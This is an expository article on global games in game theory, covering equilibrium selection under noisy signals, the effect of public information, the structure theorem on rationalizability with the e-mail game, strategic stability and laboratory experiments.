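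Talking about their signals before they act may help players coordinate. Morris and Shin add a payoff δ that a player receives whenever the other invests. If δ is zero or negative, there is an equilibrium in which the players report their signals truthfully and invest whenever it benefits them both. If δ is positive, Aumann's objection to talk before play applies, and the players cannot reach the efficient outcome by telling the truth.

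*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) shows that with more than two players, noise may not select the risk-dominant equilibrium. Suppose that three hunters each choose between a hare worth *x* and a stag worth 1 to each of them, but only if all three hunt it. If they observe *x* with noise, a hunter whose observation is exactly at the cutoff for switching to hares thinks it equally likely that none, one or both of the others will hunt the stag. Hunting the stag is then worth 1/3 on average, so the cutoff is 1/3. Harsanyi and Selten's general definition of risk dominance puts the cutoff at about 0.38 instead, and two criteria that Werner Güth helped develop put it at 1/2 and 1/4.

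With more actions, the outcome that remains as the noise vanishes may depend on the distribution of the noise. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that this outcome is unique for any number of players and actions if higher actions by the others make a higher action more attractive. Morris and Shin mention an example of the dependence with two players and four actions.

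Recent work studies noise that affects payoffs in several dimensions. Golden (2026), in *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games*, reports that Veiel showed in 2025 that in a large class of two-player games, uniqueness fails exactly when the game has a certain kind of better response cycle, in which the players take turns switching to a better action and end up where they started.

Golden proves that no such cycle exists if each player's payoff is the product of one number that depends on her own action and another that depends on her opponent's. The investment game has this form. The first number is 1 for investing and 0 for not investing, and the second is θ or θ − 1, depending on the opponent's action. When payoffs have this product form, the opponent can change how much a player's choice matters or reverse her ranking of all her actions, but he cannot reorder them in any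 other way. Together with Veiel's theorem, Golden's result implies a unique outcome for any number of actions. Without the product form, a cycle can exist even when each player has only three actions, and Golden gives an example with six moves.

Timing also affects the cutoff. In *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (2026), players can take a risky action immediately or wait. The less a payoff shrinks with delay, the better a player's signal must be for her to act immediately.

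### When players also share public information

Players often have some information in common, such as a central bank's announcement. Morris and Shin add this to the investment game by assuming that θ is normally distributed around a public signal *y* with standard deviation τ. Each player combines *y* with her private signal, which still has an error with standard deviation σ. Let κ be the expected value of θ above which players invest. It has to satisfy

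$$\kappa=\Phi\bigl(\sqrt{\gamma}\,(\kappa-y)\bigr),\qquad \gamma=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^4}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2}{\sigma^2+2\tau^2}.$$

If γ is at most 2π, the equation has one solution and iterated strict dominance leads to it. If γ is larger, several equilibria exist for some values of *y*. For example, if *y* is 1/2 and both standard deviations are 0.1, γ is about 67. There are then three equilibria in which players invest if the expected value is above a threshold. The threshold is just above 0 in one, 1/2 in another, and just below 1 in the third.

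A sufficiently precise public signal *y* restores multiple equilibria because players can use it to predict each other's estimates. If a player's estimate is higher than *y*, she expects the other player's to be closer to *y* and so probably lower than her own. If her estimate is at a cutoff, she therefore no longer thinks the other player's is equally likely to be above or below it.

Private signals must be far more precise than public ones to prevent this. If τ is 0.1, σ must be below about 0.034. If τ is 0.01, σ must be below about 0.00035, so making the public signal ten times as precise requires private signals about a hundred times as precise. *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games* (Hellwig, 2002) shows that if public information improves fast enough relative to private information, the equilibria converge to those of the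 game with known payoffs. Market prices can also make traders' private information public, and they reveal more when traders are better informed.

Even when the equilibrium is unique, it need not be the risk-dominant one. Suppose that both signals become perfectly precise while σ = τ². In the limit, players ignore *y* when estimating θ, but *y* still affects whether they invest. If *y* is 1/3, they invest only when θ is above about 0.565. Depending on *y*, the cutoff can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

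So small noise alone is not enough to select the risk-dominant equilibrium. One reply is that the relative precision of public and private signals is not fundamental, since *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* derives two sufficient conditions for uniqueness that do not refer to it. In the 2024 version of his lectures, Yildiz also discusses a case in which players are unsure how variable θ is. Investing is then the only rationalizable choice if it is risk-dominant and θ seems to have risen far above its expected value. After smaller changes, both choices can remain rationalizable.

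### Other small changes in beliefs

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, extend the objection. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief in which the other players choose only rationalizable actions. In the investment game with a known θ between 0 and 1, both actions are rationalizable. Weinstein and Yildiz show that a small change in beliefs can make either one uniquely rationalizable.

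They illustrate this with a version of the e-mail game, which Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1989. Suppose that θ is either 2/5 or −2/5, with equal probability, and that only player 1 sees it. If θ is 2/5, her computer sends player 2 a message. His computer automatically confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with probability 1/2, and the exchange ends when one is lost.

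If θ is −2/5, player 1 does not invest. If player 2 gets no message, he thinks θ is −2/5 with probability 2/3, so he does not invest either. If player 1 sent a message and got no reply, she thinks with probability 2/3 that her message never arrived and that player 2 therefore won't invest. She would invest only if she thought he would invest with probability at least 3/5, so she does not. The same argument applies after any number of messages. Neither player invests even after a hundred messages, when both know that θ is 2/5, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels.

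If the alternative to 2/5 is 6/5 instead of −2/5, the result reverses and both players always invest. Player 1 invests when θ is 6/5 because investing is dominant. At every later step, a player thinks that the other invests with probability at least 2/3, which is above the 3/5 needed to make investing the best response. Both therefore invest even when θ is 2/5, although not investing is then risk-dominant because 2/5 is below 1/2. After many messages, the players' beliefs are nearly the same in both versions up to a high level, and nearly match those under common knowledge that θ is 2/5.

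Weinstein and Yildiz prove a general version of this for finite games, assuming that every action is strictly dominant in some possible state. For any rationalizable action and any finite number of levels of belief, they find beliefs that almost agree with the original ones up to that level and make that action the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one after further small changes to those beliefs. An analyst who can check only finitely many levels of belief therefore cannot rule out any rationalizable action, and no equilibrium refinement can add a robust prediction.

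How damaging this is depends on what counts as a small change. In the e-mail game, θ is 2/5 only half the time, so before the messages go out, the situation is not close to one in which everyone knows θ is 2/5. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris counted a game as nearby only if the original payoffs had a high probability from the start. As Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge, some nearby game of this kind selects not investing when θ is 2/5, but none selects investing. They respond that many real situations have no earlier stage at which players share a prior, so only players' actual beliefs matter.

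The same issue arises with public signals. In the example where σ equals τ², players refrain from investing at θ = 0.6 only if the public signal is below about 0.24. If τ is 0.05, such a signal is more than seven standard deviations below the state. A modeller who considers so large a gap too unlikely to matter has a reason to prefer risk dominance, but that reason does not apply to a modeller who cares only about beliefs after the signals arrive.

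Other replies question the theorem's assumptions. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that assuming every action is dominant in some state means relaxing all common knowledge about payoffs, which is often an unnecessarily demanding test. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, let players slightly suspect that someone reasons only to a finite depth. Several actions can then remain rationalizable even after small changes in beliefs.

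### Why this is no counterexample to strategic stability

At any known θ between 0 and 1, both strict equilibria are stable under Kohlberg and Mertens's theory. The deletions in the global game are consistent with this because they remove rules for responding to signals, which exist only in the global game, and not actions from the game with known payoffs. Kohlberg and Mertens take the game as a full description of the situation, so if players are unsure about the payoffs, that uncertainty has to be part of the game. When deletion then leaves a single equilibrium, it is the only one that stability can select.

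The small changes used to test strategic stability also differ from the noise in a global game. If θ moves from 0.40 to 0.41 and both players know it, both equilibria remain strict. Both also survive small trembles, because each player can still be almost sure what the other will do. In the global game, a player with a signal near the cutoff cannot be almost sure of the other's action, even if she knows θ almost exactly.

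Noise has this effect only if the players' uncertainty has a common source. Carlsson and van Damme show this with another version of the stag hunt, in which each hunter has a small, independent chance *ε* of coming across a hare worth catching. Let *c* be the value of the safe choice to a hunter who meets no such hare. Hunting the stag is still an equilibrium for these hunters as long as

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}\ge c,$$

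where *n* is the number of hunters and the stag is worth 1. With three hunters and *ε* = 0.05, the left side is about 0.90, so they can still cooperate when *c* is 0.8. If they instead saw noisy signals of a common value *c*, they would stop at 1/3. As in Harsanyi's argument for mixed equilibria, small independent uncertainties do not remove the original equilibria. Carlsson and van Damme conclude that whether independent or correlated uncertainty is the better model depends on the context.

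### Experiments with noisy payoffs

In *The theory of global games on test* (2004), Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels had subjects in groups of 15 choose between a safe payoff of 20 or 50 points and a risky action. The risky action paid a random number of points between 10 and 90, but only if enough others chose it, and fewer were needed when the number was higher. In some sessions everyone saw the number, while in others each subject saw a private signal within 10 points of it.

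The theory predicts a single cutoff when signals are private, but the game has many equilibria when information is common. Subjects mostly used cutoffs in both conditions, and their behaviour was not noticeably harder to predict under common information, even though it allows many equilibria. Common information did make them more willing to take the risky action. The cutoffs also responded to changes in payoffs in the direction the theory predicts. Global games therefore describe how incentives affect play better than they describe the difference between private and common information.

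In a 2007 experiment, Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter gave subjects noisy signals in a two-player coordination game. With enough experience, the subjects learned to play the equilibrium that iterated strict dominance selects. In a second game, where learning led less clearly to the solution, some sessions had not converged after 50 periods. The results were similar when subjects knew the payoffs exactly, which suggests that many of them responded to risk and experience without reasoning through the repeated deletion of dominated strategies.

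Michal Szkup and Isabel Trevino (2020) varied the precision of the private signals and found that behaviour approached the efficient equilibrium as the signals became very precise, whereas the theory predicts the risk-dominant one. Subjects were too optimistic about what others would do when signals were precise, and too pessimistic when they were imprecise. Subjects with very precise signals seem to have stopped worrying about each other's signals, although the deletion argument requires players to keep doing so even when the errors are tiny.
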